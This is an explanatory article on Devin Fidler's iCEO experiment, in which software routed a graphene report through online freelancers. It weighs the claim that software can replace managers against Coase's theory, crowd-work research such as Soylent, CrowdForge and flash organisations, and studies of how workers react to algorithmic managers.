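# Devin Fidler, the iCEO experiment and software that manages people

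## Who is Devin Fidler, and what did he mean by the coordination economy?

Devin Fidler is a forecaster and consultant who studies how software changes the way people organise work. His team built iCEO, a software prototype that ran a writing project by handing out small tasks to online workers. In April 2015 he argued in *Harvard Business Review* that such software could replace managers. The prototype and the article reflected a broader forecast by Fidler and his colleagues, who expected a "coordination economy" in which software matches needs with the people or machines that can meet them.

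He did this work at the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a non-profit forecasting organisation in Palo Alto, California. IFTF opened in 1968 as a spin-off from the RAND Corporation. Its founders included Olaf Helmer, who had helped to develop a method for pooling experts' forecasts, and Paul Baran, an engineer whose scheme for breaking messages into packets became a foundation of the internet. IFTF's staff look for early signs of change and describe what might grow out of them over the next ten years or so, often through scenarios and imaginary products. Fidler wrote about coordination in the same way, describing what could happen without giving probabilities.

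Fidler took a history degree at the University of Colorado and an MBA in Budapest and Paris, according to Personal Democracy's speaker profile, *Devin Fidler*. He also joined the first class of Singularity University, a programme on emerging technologies sponsored by NASA and Google. The profile sums up his view of organisations as "all management is knowledge management", meaning that an organisation exists to bring what its workers know to the right place at the right time. If that is most of what managers do, a program with a good directory of workers could do much of it.

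As a research director at IFTF, Fidler also headed its Workable Futures Initiative, a programme on people who earn their living through online labour platforms. Clients use these websites to hire workers by the task or project. Examples include Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, which was formed from oDesk and Elance. In *How We'll Build a Workable Future*, Fidler and Marina Gorbis, IFTF's executive director, announced a $250,000 seed grant from the Knight Foundation. The Institute for the Future's *Workable Futures Initiative* sets out plans to interview platform workers and designers, rethink labour economics, build prototypes of better platforms and campaign in public. The programme's advisory council included the president of the Service Employees International Union, a large American trade union, and the chief executive of Upwork. By January 2026 Fidler was writing as the founder of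 Rethinkery, a strategic foresight consultancy.

### Coase and the cost of using a market

The economic reasoning behind the coordination economy goes back to Ronald Coase, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1991. Economists of the 1930s usually said that prices coordinate production, because labour and capital move to wherever they earn more. Coase (1937) pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* that this does not describe what happens inside a company, where a workman changes departments "because he is ordered to do so". He asked why companies exist at all if prices can coordinate production.

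Coase answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Economists call these transaction costs. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, in which the worker accepts a wage and agrees to obey directions within certain limits. An employer who hires for a year cannot foresee what she will need in the seventh month, so the contract states only the limits of her authority and she decides the details later. Coase expected firms to appear where very short contracts would be unsatisfactory. He thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can state the main items in advance.

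Coase used the same reasoning to explain how large a firm becomes. A firm saves money by organising work internally as long as this costs less than buying the same service on the market. But the internal cost tends to rise as the firm grows, because managers have more transactions to direct, of more kinds and in more places, and they make more mistakes. The firm stops growing when the two costs are equal, or when another firm could organise the work more cheaply.

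Software might lower M so far that a company can find a qualified stranger, agree a price and pay for the result within minutes. If O stayed the same, firms should then shrink, and work that employees used to do should move to outsiders. Gorbis drew roughly this conclusion in the Institute for the Future's *Designing a New Operating System for Work*. She described large organisations as a technology for producing at scale while keeping transaction costs low, and argued that digital platforms were creating its successor. She added that a platform worker's manager might be an algorithm that breaks jobs into tasks and routes them to whoever is qualified and free. O'Reilly's *The rise of networked platforms for physical world services* quotes a stronger claim, that the core firm should now be small, with a large network around it, because apps can do what managers used to do.

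Coase's theory supports this conclusion less strongly than people who used the theory tended to assume, because O can fall as well. He expected the telephone and the telegraph to make firms larger, since they made it cheaper to organise people at a distance. In a footnote he added that most inventions change both costs, so the effect on firms depends on which cost falls further. Software for payroll, stock and scheduling lowers the cost of running a company, and a freelance website lowers the cost of hiring outside it.

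Economists have the same disagreement about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. *The Headless Firm* (2026) makes the case for smaller firms, but says that governance requirements and the cost of replacing core record systems will keep large parts of existing companies intact. By contrast, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how a few very large firms could come to operate across a wide range of industries if agents make it cheap to keep many different capabilities within one company.

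Some legal scholars object to the calculation itself. *Valuing Employment*, a law review article, traces how opponents of the employment relationship extend Coase's argument into a case for independent contracting and automation. The Roosevelt Institute's *Coworkers Not Contractors* replies that lasting employment produces trust, collaboration and a sense of belonging, which no algorithm can generate on demand. If that is right, a company that replaces its employees with platform workers may save on both costs but lose these benefits, which neither cost includes.

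### The 2012 toolkit

Fidler had worked on the forecast since at least 2012, when he, Jason Tester, Rod Falcon and Anthony Townsend wrote a toolkit on coordination for the Institute for the Future (IFTF). According to IFTF's project page, *Future of Coordination*, the institute gave the toolkit to members that November and to the public in June 2013. The four divided the internet's history into stages. People first used it to communicate, and then companies used it for commerce. They wrote that a shift towards coordination seemed to be starting, with people using the network to organise things that happen offline, such as hiring a temporary worker, renting out a car or getting a pothole mended. They expected hierarchies to give way to arrangements in which an organisation could switch resources on and off as needed, "including human resources".

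The toolkit is a set of workshop cards. Six cards each describe a coordination mechanism, with existing examples, invented products and questions for the reader's own organisation. Two of the six directly concern management.

The first is "human task routing", the use of software to send each task to a suitable worker and its result to the next step. In its simple form, a program matches one task to the most qualified person available. The more ambitious form coordinates a long series of tasks to make a finished product. One of the card's examples was Soylent, a word processor that sent small writing and editing jobs to anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk. The invented products included a "Virtual Foreman", which would manage production crews using real-time feedback.

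Task routing needs work split into micro-tasks, each small enough for someone who knows nothing about the whole project. Forecasters had long talked of a "Hollywood model", in which a team forms for one project and then disbands. Another page of the toolkit predicted that the next decade would go well beyond that, with organisations dividing a job into dozens or hundreds of micro-tasks and software matching each one to a contributor's skill, interest or location.

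Coase's account of the employment contract shows why this division matters. He thought employers need authority because they cannot specify labour in advance. A micro-task is specified in advance, down to the form of the result, so a ten-minute contract is enough and nobody has to give further orders. But somebody must work out the pieces, their order and the standard each has to meet before the first worker starts, and that is easier for a job whose steps are already familiar.

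Fidler and his co-authors put two warnings on the card. They wrote that human task routing "can undermine learning and knowledge accumulation". A worker who handles one fragment and leaves takes away whatever she learned, and no colleague sees enough of the project to learn from the whole. They also wrote that task routing "requires a new set of management skills", and asked how an organisation could begin to train people in them. On the micro-task page they asked who would check the quality of the submissions. So in 2012 they still assumed that a person would manage the crowd, though with different skills from an office manager's.

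The human role is much smaller on the second card, "autonomous algorithms". The authors expected programmers to set background software to managing people as well as physical systems. They imagined "corp bots" that would run electronic businesses, decide when to make transactions and even found new companies. They wrote that it would at some point be possible to design whole organisations around algorithms, "with just a handful of humans in charge". They worried that people would lose control of the programs by losing or forgetting the master passwords, and that the programs might then react in volatile ways to unexpected events and to one another. Their evidence was Knight Capital, an American brokerage that lost $440 million in August 2012 through faulty trading software. That case shows how fast an automated system can do damage in a market, where every action is electronic. It is weaker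 evidence about programs that manage people, who work more slowly and can object.

Tester described most plainly where this might lead, in an article that Innovation Toronto republished. He credited the idea of a "new coordination economy" to his work with Fidler, and asked readers to imagine an app that builds a house. The app would first help the customer adapt a design. It would then order and track the materials, hire workers and coordinate them through each stage of building, file the government paperwork, and contract for site cleanup and landscaping. Separate services already did parts of this in other fields. Uber matched drivers with passengers, and oDesk matched freelancers with clients. Tester proposed linking the steps in one program, which would start each step when the previous one was complete, as a general contractor does on a building site.

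### "Prosperity by Design"

Fidler and Gorbis explained the idea most fully in *Prosperity By Design* in September 2016. By then they were describing a worldwide "digital coordination economy", in which algorithms match those who need something with those who can supply it, and either party may be a machine. They saw platforms such as Uber and Upwork, which match people with people, as only its first stage.

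In the next stage, software would act on both sides of a transaction. Fidler and Gorbis thought that automating demand might prove more important than automating supply, the usual focus of discussions about automation. Their example was a self-driving car that owns itself. It would carry commuters at rush hour, food in the evening and medical packages at night, and it would buy its own fuel, order its own repairs and pay dividends to investors. They supported this with an estimate that three-quarters of trades on the New York Stock Exchange were already automated. The comparison supports only part of their argument, because trading programs buy and sell on behalf of owners, and a car that owns itself would need a legal standing that those programs do not have.

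Their argument about work starts from what they called its "atomization", an idea modelled on Baran's packets. Just as a network carries a message in small pieces, many people can each do a small piece of a project. Wikipedia's volunteers and the 400 journalists who analysed the Panama Papers had shown how much a dispersed group could produce, and iCEO applied the same logic to paid work. But they warned that atomised work "creates blueprints for further automation". Once a task has a defined input and output, a machine can take it over without changing the other steps. An Uber driver already controls only one step, since software finds the passenger and plans the route, and Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, had said that human drivers were a transitional stage.

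For this reason Fidler and Gorbis feared for the American middle class. They traced it to a large unionised workforce and a broad tier of middle managers, both strengthened by political settlements such as the New Deal. Platforms hire by the task, which leaves little for a union to organise around, and coordination software does work that middle managers used to do. Fidler and Gorbis saw no reason to assume that the old supports would carry over, and compared the middle class to taxi owners facing Uber. Investors in some regions were already earning well from on-demand work, while the earnings of Uber's drivers in the United States had fallen.

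Two months later, the Institute for the Future (IFTF) gave more detail in *Work, Interrupted* (2016), for which Fidler was the contact. *Work, Interrupted* repeated a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that up to 540 million people could benefit from online talent platforms by 2025. It also cited a survey by the software company Intuit in which 57% of platform workers said they were not getting enough work. IFTF's researchers listed nine economic anomalies, including discrimination and odd effects of reputation scores and price-setting. They thought these showed that labour platforms fall well short of the near-perfect markets people often take them for. This complicates the simple reading of Coase, because a platform can make it quick to find a worker while leaving other costs in place, some of which fall on the worker.

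Fidler and Gorbis proposed four remedies. The first was to build "positive platforms", designed to provide good incomes and conditions for workers as well as profits for owners. For instance, a platform that ranks workers by reputation should show them how it calculates their scores and how they can raise them. The second was to create new services for platform workers to replace what came with a traditional job, such as training, career advice and collective bargaining. The third was a new safety net, for which they mentioned a universal basic income, cooperative ownership of platforms and portable benefits, which follow a worker from one client to the next.

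Finally, they discussed regulation, where they wanted to loosen some rules and consider adding others. They asked whether trade certificates were still necessary when platforms display a worker's record, and whether governments should regulate the algorithms that decide who gets offered work. But they also cited evidence of racial bias in customer ratings, which makes those ratings a poor substitute for certificates.

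Most of this is an agenda for discussion, without costs or a timetable. The most concrete scheme in IFTF's writing of the period came from two outsiders, the union leader David Rolf and the investor Nick Hanauer. Gorbis described their proposal for a "Shared Security Account". Every company that used a worker would pay its share into the account, and the worker would keep it.

Fidler returned to the design of technology in January 2026, in a short essay for a non-scientific canvass of experts by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026). Fidler (2026) predicted a turn to "techno-animism", in which people treat software as an actor with its own intentions because it speaks, remembers and acts. He suggested, "only half-joking", that it might be time for a "Humans Union", and said his one wish would be to bring a pro-social culture back into technology.

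## How did iCEO work, and what did the experiment show?

iCEO was a working version of the human task routing that the 2012 toolkit had described on a workshop card. Fidler's team tested it by having it run the production of a research report on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Fidler and Gorbis explained that they chose a report because it is intellectually demanding and because many businesses depend on producing such work. It was also the kind of work that IFTF's own staff did, so they already knew the steps.

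Nearly everything public about the test comes from the team. Fidler described it in his *Harvard Business Review* article, and again with Gorbis in 2016. The Institute for the Future lists coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, *Forbes* and Computerworld during 2015. But the journalists who gave details took them from Fidler, so their reports do not independently confirm his results.

### From recipe to finished report

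Fidler called a project's plan a "recipe", a written sequence of steps that divides a complex job into simpler ones. iCEO followed the recipe from start to finish. According to Computerworld's *Think your management job is safe?*, a user would drag "virtual assembly lines" into place on a screen and run them from a dashboard. iCEO could reach people through oDesk, Uber, email and text messages.

Fidler credited APIs with making this possible, in a passage that Gerald Huff, a software engineer at Tesla, quoted in 2015. An API (application programming interface) lets one program give instructions to another, so a program can post a job on a freelance website and collect the result without anyone filling in a form.

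To start the graphene report, iCEO posted a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk asking workers to list articles on how graphene is produced. The task suited these workers because people can find articles about graphene without being able to judge them. Several people doing the same search will find some of the same articles, so the next step was to remove duplicates. Fidler and Gorbis do not say whether software or a person did this, though a program can do it easily.

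iCEO then passed the list to technical analysts on oDesk, who extracted the main findings and put them in order. This was probably the step that needed the most skill, because the analysts had to decide which findings mattered and how they fitted together. Writers whom Computerworld places on Elance, then a separate website, turned the findings into continuous text. The text went to a pool of subject experts for review, and after them to a series of editors, proofreaders and fact-checkers.

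People therefore did all the reading, writing and reviewing. iCEO sent out the tasks, found workers to do them and moved each result to the next group. Fidler and Gorbis wrote that it used "a bit of machine learning and AI" to match people with tasks, but did not say how much of the matching this covered. They also described iCEO as a system that divides complex work into small tasks, which is harder to credit to the software because the team had already set out the division in the recipe it wrote.

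Fidler also said that iCEO had automated hiring and quality assurance. In the passage that Huff quoted, he added in brackets that the hiring of oDesk contractors was itself an oDesk assignment. iCEO passed the task to a paid freelancer, who chose which other freelancers to hire. Much of the quality assurance seems to have worked in the same way, since the checks that Fidler and Gorbis describe were done by the experts, editors, proofreaders and fact-checkers. "Automated" here seems to mean that nobody at IFTF had to do the work or ask for it each time.

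The accounts don't include what iCEO did when a step went wrong, for example if an analyst missed half the important findings or a writer stopped answering messages. In *No, managers cannot be replaced by software*, the management consultant Raymond Hofmann asked what would happen if an intermediate result fell short, or if a worker had a good idea that meant changing the process. A recipe's author can write a rule in advance for the first problem, such as sending the task to a second worker, but it is much harder to write one for a good idea.

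### What the team reported

The report was 124 pages long and ready to print. To produce it, iCEO routed tasks to 23 people around the world, who also made 60 images and graphs. Fidler wrote that his team "rarely needed to intervene", even to check individual parts as they came in, and that the quality of the report and the speed of the work amazed them.

Huff estimated that preparation took a few hours, spent defining tasks. That figure cannot include the time spent building the software, and Fidler and Gorbis mention "a few practice runs" before the successful one. They expected the effort to be worthwhile over time because a team can reuse a recipe for other projects of the same type. This is plausible for reports on how materials are made, since a second report could follow the same steps with a different search term, but they gave no example of a recipe being reused this way.

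IFTF also ran pilots in sales, quality assurance and hiring. Computerworld called the results "surprisingly positive", but neither it nor Fidler and Gorbis gave any figures for them, so the pilots add little to the evidence from the graphene report.

### Where the accounts differ

The most important difference between the accounts is how long the work took. Becker's Hospital Review's *The automated CEO* quotes Fidler's 2015 article, in which he wrote that the research took three days instead of the usual several weeks. He wrote that the full report took weeks, where a traditional team would "probably" have needed months. Computerworld gives the same two comparisons. In 2016, however, Fidler and Gorbis wrote that the whole result took three days instead of the typical several weeks.

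The earlier version is more likely to be right, because Fidler wrote it closer to the event and it separates the two stages. The 2016 figures, three days against several weeks, are also the same ones he had earlier given for the research alone, so the later essay may have applied them to the whole report. The difference matters because producing a 124-page illustrated report in three days would be extraordinary, whereas a well-organised group of freelancers might manage it in several weeks without special software.

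The accounts also disagree about the client. Huff and Becker's Hospital Review say iCEO prepared the report for a Fortune 50 company, while Computerworld says the client was hypothetical. A real client would have had reason to complain about a bad report, so its verdict would have been the closest thing to an outside test of quality, but no account includes one.

Some retellings also gave the software more credit than Fidler had. He wrote that his team rarely intervened, but Becker's Hospital Review reported that the project needed no intervention. In the passage Huff quoted, Fidler listed the images and graphs among the tasks iCEO routed to people. But Computerworld wrote that iCEO had created them, and Fidler and Gorbis later wrote that it had "generated" them.

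### How strong is the evidence?

The graphene report shows that a program could take a long piece of knowledge work through a series of freelancers with little help from its owners, which was an achievement in 2015. The report is weak evidence that iCEO did the job better, faster or more cheaply than a human manager would have, because the team published one showcase project with no comparison.

TechWell's *Automated Executives* (2018) points out that the "months" a traditional team would have needed for such a report were the iCEO team's own guess. Apparently no second team wrote a report on the same subject for comparison. The people who praised the report's quality had built the software, and it appears that no outside readers rated the report without knowing who or what had managed the work.

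IFTF does not seem to have published the cost either, so readers cannot tell whether iCEO saved money on management, on wages or on neither, or how much cheap labour contributed to its speed. *The Future of Crowd Work* (Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, 2013) cited estimates that Mechanical Turk paid an average of about $2 an hour, with no benefits. The oDesk analysts and editors presumably earned more.

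A fair test would compare iCEO with a human project manager who had the same freelancers, budget and subject. If the manager had a permanent office team instead, any difference might come from using many freelancers at once rather than from the software. The test would need several reports, each randomly assigned to iCEO or the manager. Experts who did not know how each report was made would rate it and count its factual errors. The researchers would also record how long each report took, what the workers earned, and how many hours staff spent on recipes, hiring and repairs.

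Such a test should include subjects for which the recipe's author does not know the right steps. A report on how graphene is made has a fairly predictable outline, because the work is to find and summarise published methods. An investigation into why a product is failing may need a different plan after the first day. Kittur and colleagues had already warned that one person may not be able to specify every subtask beforehand, and that the subtasks may change as the work goes on.

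### Why the review steps matter

A chain of small tasks can fail even when each worker is reliable. Suppose a report passes through six steps, each with a 95% chance of producing work good enough for the next. If the steps fail independently and nobody repairs earlier mistakes, the chance that all six succeed is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. At 90% per step, it falls to about 53%.

These percentages are invented, and they may overstate the accuracy of crowd work. Li, Manns and colleagues (2019), in *Dropping the Baton?*, note that studies of crowd work often report accuracy of around 60%, though sometimes above 90%. iCEO's later steps used specialists, who should be more accurate than that in their own fields, but its first step relied on Mechanical Turk.

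If a reviewer catches half the faults at each step and someone then redoes the faulty work properly, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance that all six steps succeed rises to about 86%. Catching half is realistic for ordinary crowd workers. Soylent's designers measured about that rate when they tested the checking stage of their word processor, which the toolkit had cited.

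Soylent divided editing into three stages. To shorten a paragraph, it had about ten Mechanical Turk workers mark phrases that could be cut, and selected those that at least a fifth of them had marked. Three to five others rewrote each phrase, and another three to five voted on the rewrites. The designers separated the stages because they had found that roughly 30% of the raw work on open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did the least they could, and others changed far more than the task required. In a test of the shortening tool, 37 of 126 suggested rewrites were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of these, but they also removed 15 grammatical ones.

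Simple multiplication may also be too pessimistic, because later workers sometimes correct earlier mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this with 325 crowd workers and a fictional terrorist plot that a previous crowd had failed to solve. The workers had to identify the target from 15 invented intelligence reports, including five meant to mislead them. Each group passed its analysis to the next in a five-step pipeline, and no expert intervened. Errors arose at every step and carried forward, but later steps partly corrected both false leads and missed clues.

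Li and colleagues also describe an opposite habit, "teammate inaccuracy blindness", in which people assume that a partner's earlier work is sound and build on it without checking. iCEO guarded against this by hiring some people specifically to check. Even so, a fact-checker reading the finished text can find a false sentence much more easily than a missing topic. If the workers on Mechanical Turk had overlooked an important way of making graphene, the subject experts were the most likely to notice.

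### Other systems for writing with a crowd

iCEO was not the first program to coordinate strangers in a complex writing task. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had presented one called CrowdForge in 2011, with a better test than IFTF published. CrowdForge first asked a worker to outline an article. It then asked several others to find one fact each for every heading, and another worker to turn each set of facts into a paragraph. The researchers used it to produce five articles about New York City, which took an average of 36 small tasks and cost $3.26 each.

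They also paid eight people about the same amount to each write a whole article alone, and asked other workers to rate all the articles on a five-point scale. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75, while the Simple English Wikipedia entry scored 3.95. The differences are small, and the raters were crowd workers with no special knowledge. But the test had a comparison group and a published cost. It also showed that one poor outline spoiled every later step of the article built on it.

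A year after Fidler's article, another Carnegie Mellon team and the engineering company Bosch presented the Knowledge Accelerator, which went further by letting the plan change. Spice (2016) explains in *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* that the system's software sorted what workers had found, used the result to assign new tasks, and built the article's structure as the material came in. According to *Crowd-augmented cognition* (2016), workers found good sources, extracted useful passages, grouped them by topic and chose pictures. They earned $1 for each five-to-ten-minute task, and no human editor oversaw the work as a whole.

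The Carnegie Mellon team tried it on 11 questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. Each article cost about $100. Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, including the top five Google results, except on questions about travel. The reviewers were again crowd workers, who can judge whether advice is clear and useful more easily than whether it is correct. Spice reports that Niki Kittur, one of the researchers, thought such systems would be limited to very simple tasks if they fixed a structure in advance and filled in the blanks. iCEO was closer to that approach, although its analysts could arrange the findings as they saw fit.

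Splitting work, passing it on and having other workers check it were already familiar methods when Fidler's team tried them. iCEO was also not the only system to use skilled freelancers. Quartz's *Robots are replacing managers too* describes "flash teams" at Stanford, in which software assembled a group of freelancers and handed tasks between them. iCEO was new mainly in what it combined and in its scale. It used several websites within one project, with Mechanical Turk for simple searching and oDesk for specialist work, and it treated hiring as another task to send out. The result was also far longer than a CrowdForge article, which averaged 658 words.

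## Is assigning and checking tasks the same as managing?

Fidler used the graphene report to support a much larger claim, that software could take over the work of managers, including senior executives. Published accounts of his *Harvard Business Review* article preserve the main steps of the argument:

1. Management is "an information-intensive activity", so much of it consists of knowing what needs doing, who can do it and how far the work has got.
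2. People once thought that skilled craft work was too complex to automate. During the Industrial Revolution, manufacturers divided it into separate steps, and automation became normal.
3. APIs now let software send work to people and track it, so software can do the same to management.
4. Software can therefore replace managers, and executives are not exempt.

Fidler expected APIs to go beyond simple processes and "help conceptualize and oversee an endless variety of projects" (quoted by Huff). He also thought shareholders would soon compare executives' salaries with the cost of software, as they had done with line workers and office managers. "It will not be possible to hide in the c-suite for much longer," he wrote, according to Computerworld. Computerworld also reported that IFTF needed another year or two to make the technology ready for large companies.

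The comparison with craft work shows that people can be wrong about which jobs machines will never do, but not that management will divide into steps as weaving did. In *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework*, Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi treat how far work can be divided as an open question and look for answers in the history of paying workers by the piece.

Mass production also complicates the comparison, because it needed many managers to coordinate it. Vertesi and Enriquez (2025), in *The Ghost of Middle Management*, cite figures showing that American firms had 18 administrators for every 100 workers in 1929 and 30 in 1970. Fidler could reply that software is now good at this kind of coordination. But that would not be enough to support his conclusion about executives, because their high salaries give shareholders a reason to want a replacement but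 don't show that one exists.

### Which parts of management did iCEO perform?

A manager's job has several parts, and in the graphene project iCEO shared them with its makers and with the freelancers.

| Part of a manager's job | Who did it for the graphene report |
|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Fidler's team chose the subject and the type of report |
| Dividing the work | The team wrote the recipe |
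| Staffing | iCEO posted tasks and matched people to them, but a freelancer hired the oDesk contractors |
| Scheduling | iCEO started each step and passed the results along |
| Checking quality | iCEO sent the work to experts, editors, proofreaders and fact-checkers, who checked it |
| Handling surprises | Presumably the team, which rarely had to intervene |
| Motivating and developing people | The freelancers worked for pay, and no account mentions training or mentoring |
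| Taking responsibility | Presumably IFTF, since a program cannot answer for a bad report |

Scheduling seems to be the only part that iCEO did alone, but it also organised much of the staffing and checking. That makes it an early example of algorithmic management, the now common use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate people's work. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes call centres where programs monitor calls and keystrokes, and warehouses where wearable devices track workers' movements. Huff points out that at Uber, software assigns and supervises the work, while customers' ratings serve as the performance review.

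Software can assign and check tasks without choosing goals, helping a worker improve or taking the blame. Whether iCEO "managed" the project therefore depends partly on how much of a manager's job consists of those other duties.

### Hofmann's objection

In May 2015, Hofmann replied to Fidler on the blog of the Global Peter Drucker Forum, a conference named after the management writer. He called iCEO's work "micro-management" at best, because the manager already knows every step, tells people what to do and checks that they have done it. He thought iCEO handled the mechanical side of writing a report and ignored the people involved.

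Hofmann asked about poor intermediate work and good ideas that arrive midway. He also asked whether people would do better work if they knew what they were contributing to, or could talk to the others on the project. He pointed out that freelancers rely on ratings and comments to win more work, and asked whether they would work for iCEO again if its feedback was missing or generic.

Fidler has good answers to some of these questions. A program can send every worker a summary of the whole project at almost no cost. It can also help people work with colleagues they know, which seems to matter even online. In *Huddler* (Salehi, McCabe and colleagues, 2017), small teams of Mechanical Turk workers wrote five short advertisements, with ten minutes for each. Some teams stayed together, while others got new members every round. The researchers then ran the advertisements on Google. The two groups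 did about equally well over the first three rounds, but by the fifth, the stable teams' advertisements had a click rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.14% for the reshuffled teams.

That result supports Hofmann, since iCEO's workers had no such chance to get used to one another. But Salehi and colleagues also built software that looked for available workers who already knew each other. By the last day of a seven-day trial with 211 workers, it was assembling familiar teams in an average of 18 minutes, while teams in the control group waited more than an hour. Both studies were short, and writing a small advertisement is much simpler than most office projects. Still, they suggest that the isolation of iCEO's workers was a design choice.

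Software can also improve feedback. Human clients are often poor at it because they dislike giving bad ratings. Bernstein reports in *In A Flash* that Mechanical Turk workers often have acceptance rates above 97% whatever the quality of their work. He and his collaborators designed a rating system, Boomerang, that gives a client's highest-rated workers first access to that client's next tasks. A client who inflates a weak worker's score is then more likely to get that worker again. In field experiments, the ratings moved closer to what people privately thought.

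A recipe can also partly remedy poor intermediate work by including a rule for it. Somebody still has to recognise that a piece is poor, but iCEO could hire people to do that.

Hofmann agreed that traditional hierarchies no longer suit modern organisations, partly because they reward micro-managers, who drive talented people away. He expected software to take over many "mechanical, non-value added tasks" of management and to replace the micro-managers who perform them. Fidler could therefore reply that they agree about much of what will happen. If a middle manager spends most of the week assigning work and chasing it, software threatens that job whether or not the work is called managing. This reply gives much less support to Fidler's claim about executives, who are supposed to spend their time on the parts of management that iCEO left to its makers.

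The two men still differ over a distinction Hofmann took from Drucker, between doing the next thing right and "doing the next right thing". iCEO followed a recipe that specified what came next. Deciding what ought to come next is partly a moral question, and Hofmann thought only people could answer it. He gave little argument for this, but researchers have tested a narrower version of the problem by having software coordinate work that nobody can plan in advance.

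### What happens when the plan has to change

When people can plan the work, the evidence supports Fidler. According to *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Stanford's software-run flash teams produced design prototypes and animated films in half the work time of self-managed teams. The comparison shows that organised handovers save time, but not whether software organises them better than a good project manager would, because the other teams had to manage themselves.

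Some of the same researchers then tried flash teams on more open-ended projects. *Flash Organizations*, by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, reports that the teams kept failing because nobody could divide the goals into tasks completely in advance. Bernstein explains that software can assign tasks and check for errors only if its designers have defined the possible actions beforehand. They could do this for turning a sketch of an interface into a prototype, but not for designing a whole product. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) argues more generally that fixed workflows constrain complex work.

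In 2017 the group presented an alternative, the flash organisation. It gave online workers roles and team leaders, as on a film crew, and let any member propose a change to the plan, which the person one level up accepted or rejected. A program called Foundry kept the plan up to date, advertised new roles to freelancers who had already passed a skills test, and showed each new worker the project's purpose and the tasks before and after their own. Foundry filled a role in a median of about 14 minutes, compared with 15 hours when leaders interviewed and chose people themselves.

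Valentine and colleagues recruited three outside leaders and gave each a budget and six weeks. One made an app for ambulance crews to send details of injured patients to a hospital, another made a storytelling card game, and the third made a web portal for planning client workshops. Altogether, 93 workers completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours, at a cost of about $89,000. Three independent experts judged that each product met its goal and was of at least average quality.

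The plans changed 566 times, and some of the changes would have been very hard to put in a recipe. After testing the ambulance app with users, its leader had to redesign it for severe injuries, which added 15 tasks. He also began to wonder whether the app complied with American medical privacy law. The freelance website had no experts in that law, so he hired a security engineer in Cairo to learn it and put the engineer in touch with a university compliance officer. Fidler could add a legal check to the recipe for the next medical app only because a person had noticed that this one needed it.

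The card game's leaders hired 12 poets to write verses for the cards, found that the verses lacked a common tone, and hired another poet to revise them. The workshop portal's leader disliked one designer's drawings but thought he was good at leading people, so the leader put the designer in charge of the design team and gave his drawing tasks to others.

Foundry therefore took over much of the hiring and record-keeping, while people still made the decisions. Of the 93 workers hired, 22 were team leads, so nearly a quarter had some managerial role. Team leads proposed 68% of the changes. Ordinary workers proposed about 9%, according to the figures for each project. The text of the paper gives 22%, but it seems to have swapped their share with the leaders'. Either way, some of the ordinary workers' ideas got into the plan, so the answer to Hofmann's question about good ideas is a mixture of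 software and human judgement.

This was a demonstration without a control group, so it cannot show that flash organisations work better than ordinary teams or than iCEO. The researchers also helped the leaders use Foundry, though they did not help them make decisions. Some workers complained that there was too little planning because the plan was so easy to change.

### How people react to a software manager

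Hofmann doubted that people would tolerate micro-management better from a machine than from a person. Studies of this have had mixed results, partly because of their methods. In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) found that people who imagine having an AI manager usually expect to dislike it, while workers who already have one are often more positive. Neither kind of evidence is very reliable. People are bad at predicting their own feelings, and they have read many alarming stories about Amazon's warehouses. Workers who already have an AI manager may be afraid to criticise it if their jobs are insecure.

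The three researchers therefore ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk, where 504 people worked under AI or human management. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, commitment or how fairly they felt treated. This is some evidence against a strong general dislike of AI managers, though the experiment could have missed a small difference. It is also weak evidence about permanent jobs, because Mechanical Turk workers have no long-term commitment to a client and never meet their managers in person. They may not expect much from a human manager either.

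A later experiment made pay depend on the manager's judgement. Dong and colleagues recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft and asked them to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. One group had human managers. A second was managed by a program that applied rules about how quickly players progressed, and a third by a program trained on crowd workers' ratings of recorded games. A fourth group had human managers who received the rule-based program's advice.

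Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round and the rule-based program paid 18 cents, yet the researchers found no clear drop in how motivated the program's players were or how fair they thought their ratings were. Players who got a lower rating than they had given themselves tended to feel unfairly treated by a human manager, but much less so by the rule-based program. The program that had learned from crowd workers paid only 11 cents, and its players became less motivated and felt less fairly treated.

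So people may accept a harsh judgement from software that they would resent from a person, at least for 40 minutes. This counts only partly against Hofmann's guess, because the players decided for themselves how to make the pickaxe and nobody micro-managed them. It isn't clearly good news for Fidler either. The rule-based program rated 88% of performances as intermediate and only 1% as advanced, whereas human managers rated 46% as advanced. An organisation can learn from complaints that its ratings are too low, and Dong and colleagues worry that software could cut pay without provoking complaints.

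### Unpaid management and the missing promotion

Some management also continues after a company removes its managers, because the workers do it themselves. Vertesi and Enriquez call this "partial replacement". They argue that companies such as Uber automate the scheduling and tracking that middle managers used to do and leave drivers to handle whatever depends on local circumstances.

They illustrate this with interviews from 2019 with 40 drivers for Uber, Lyft and Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery service. One driver used spreadsheet skills from graduate school to work out when driving would pay. Another spent four or five hours every morning trying to claim a delivery shift, because the app released shifts at random times. Drivers found the companies' training videos vague or obvious, so they taught one another in online groups. Drivers also had to improvise without the authority to do so.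 For example, a driver who takes a sensible detour around a washed-out bridge may be penalised for ignoring the app's route.

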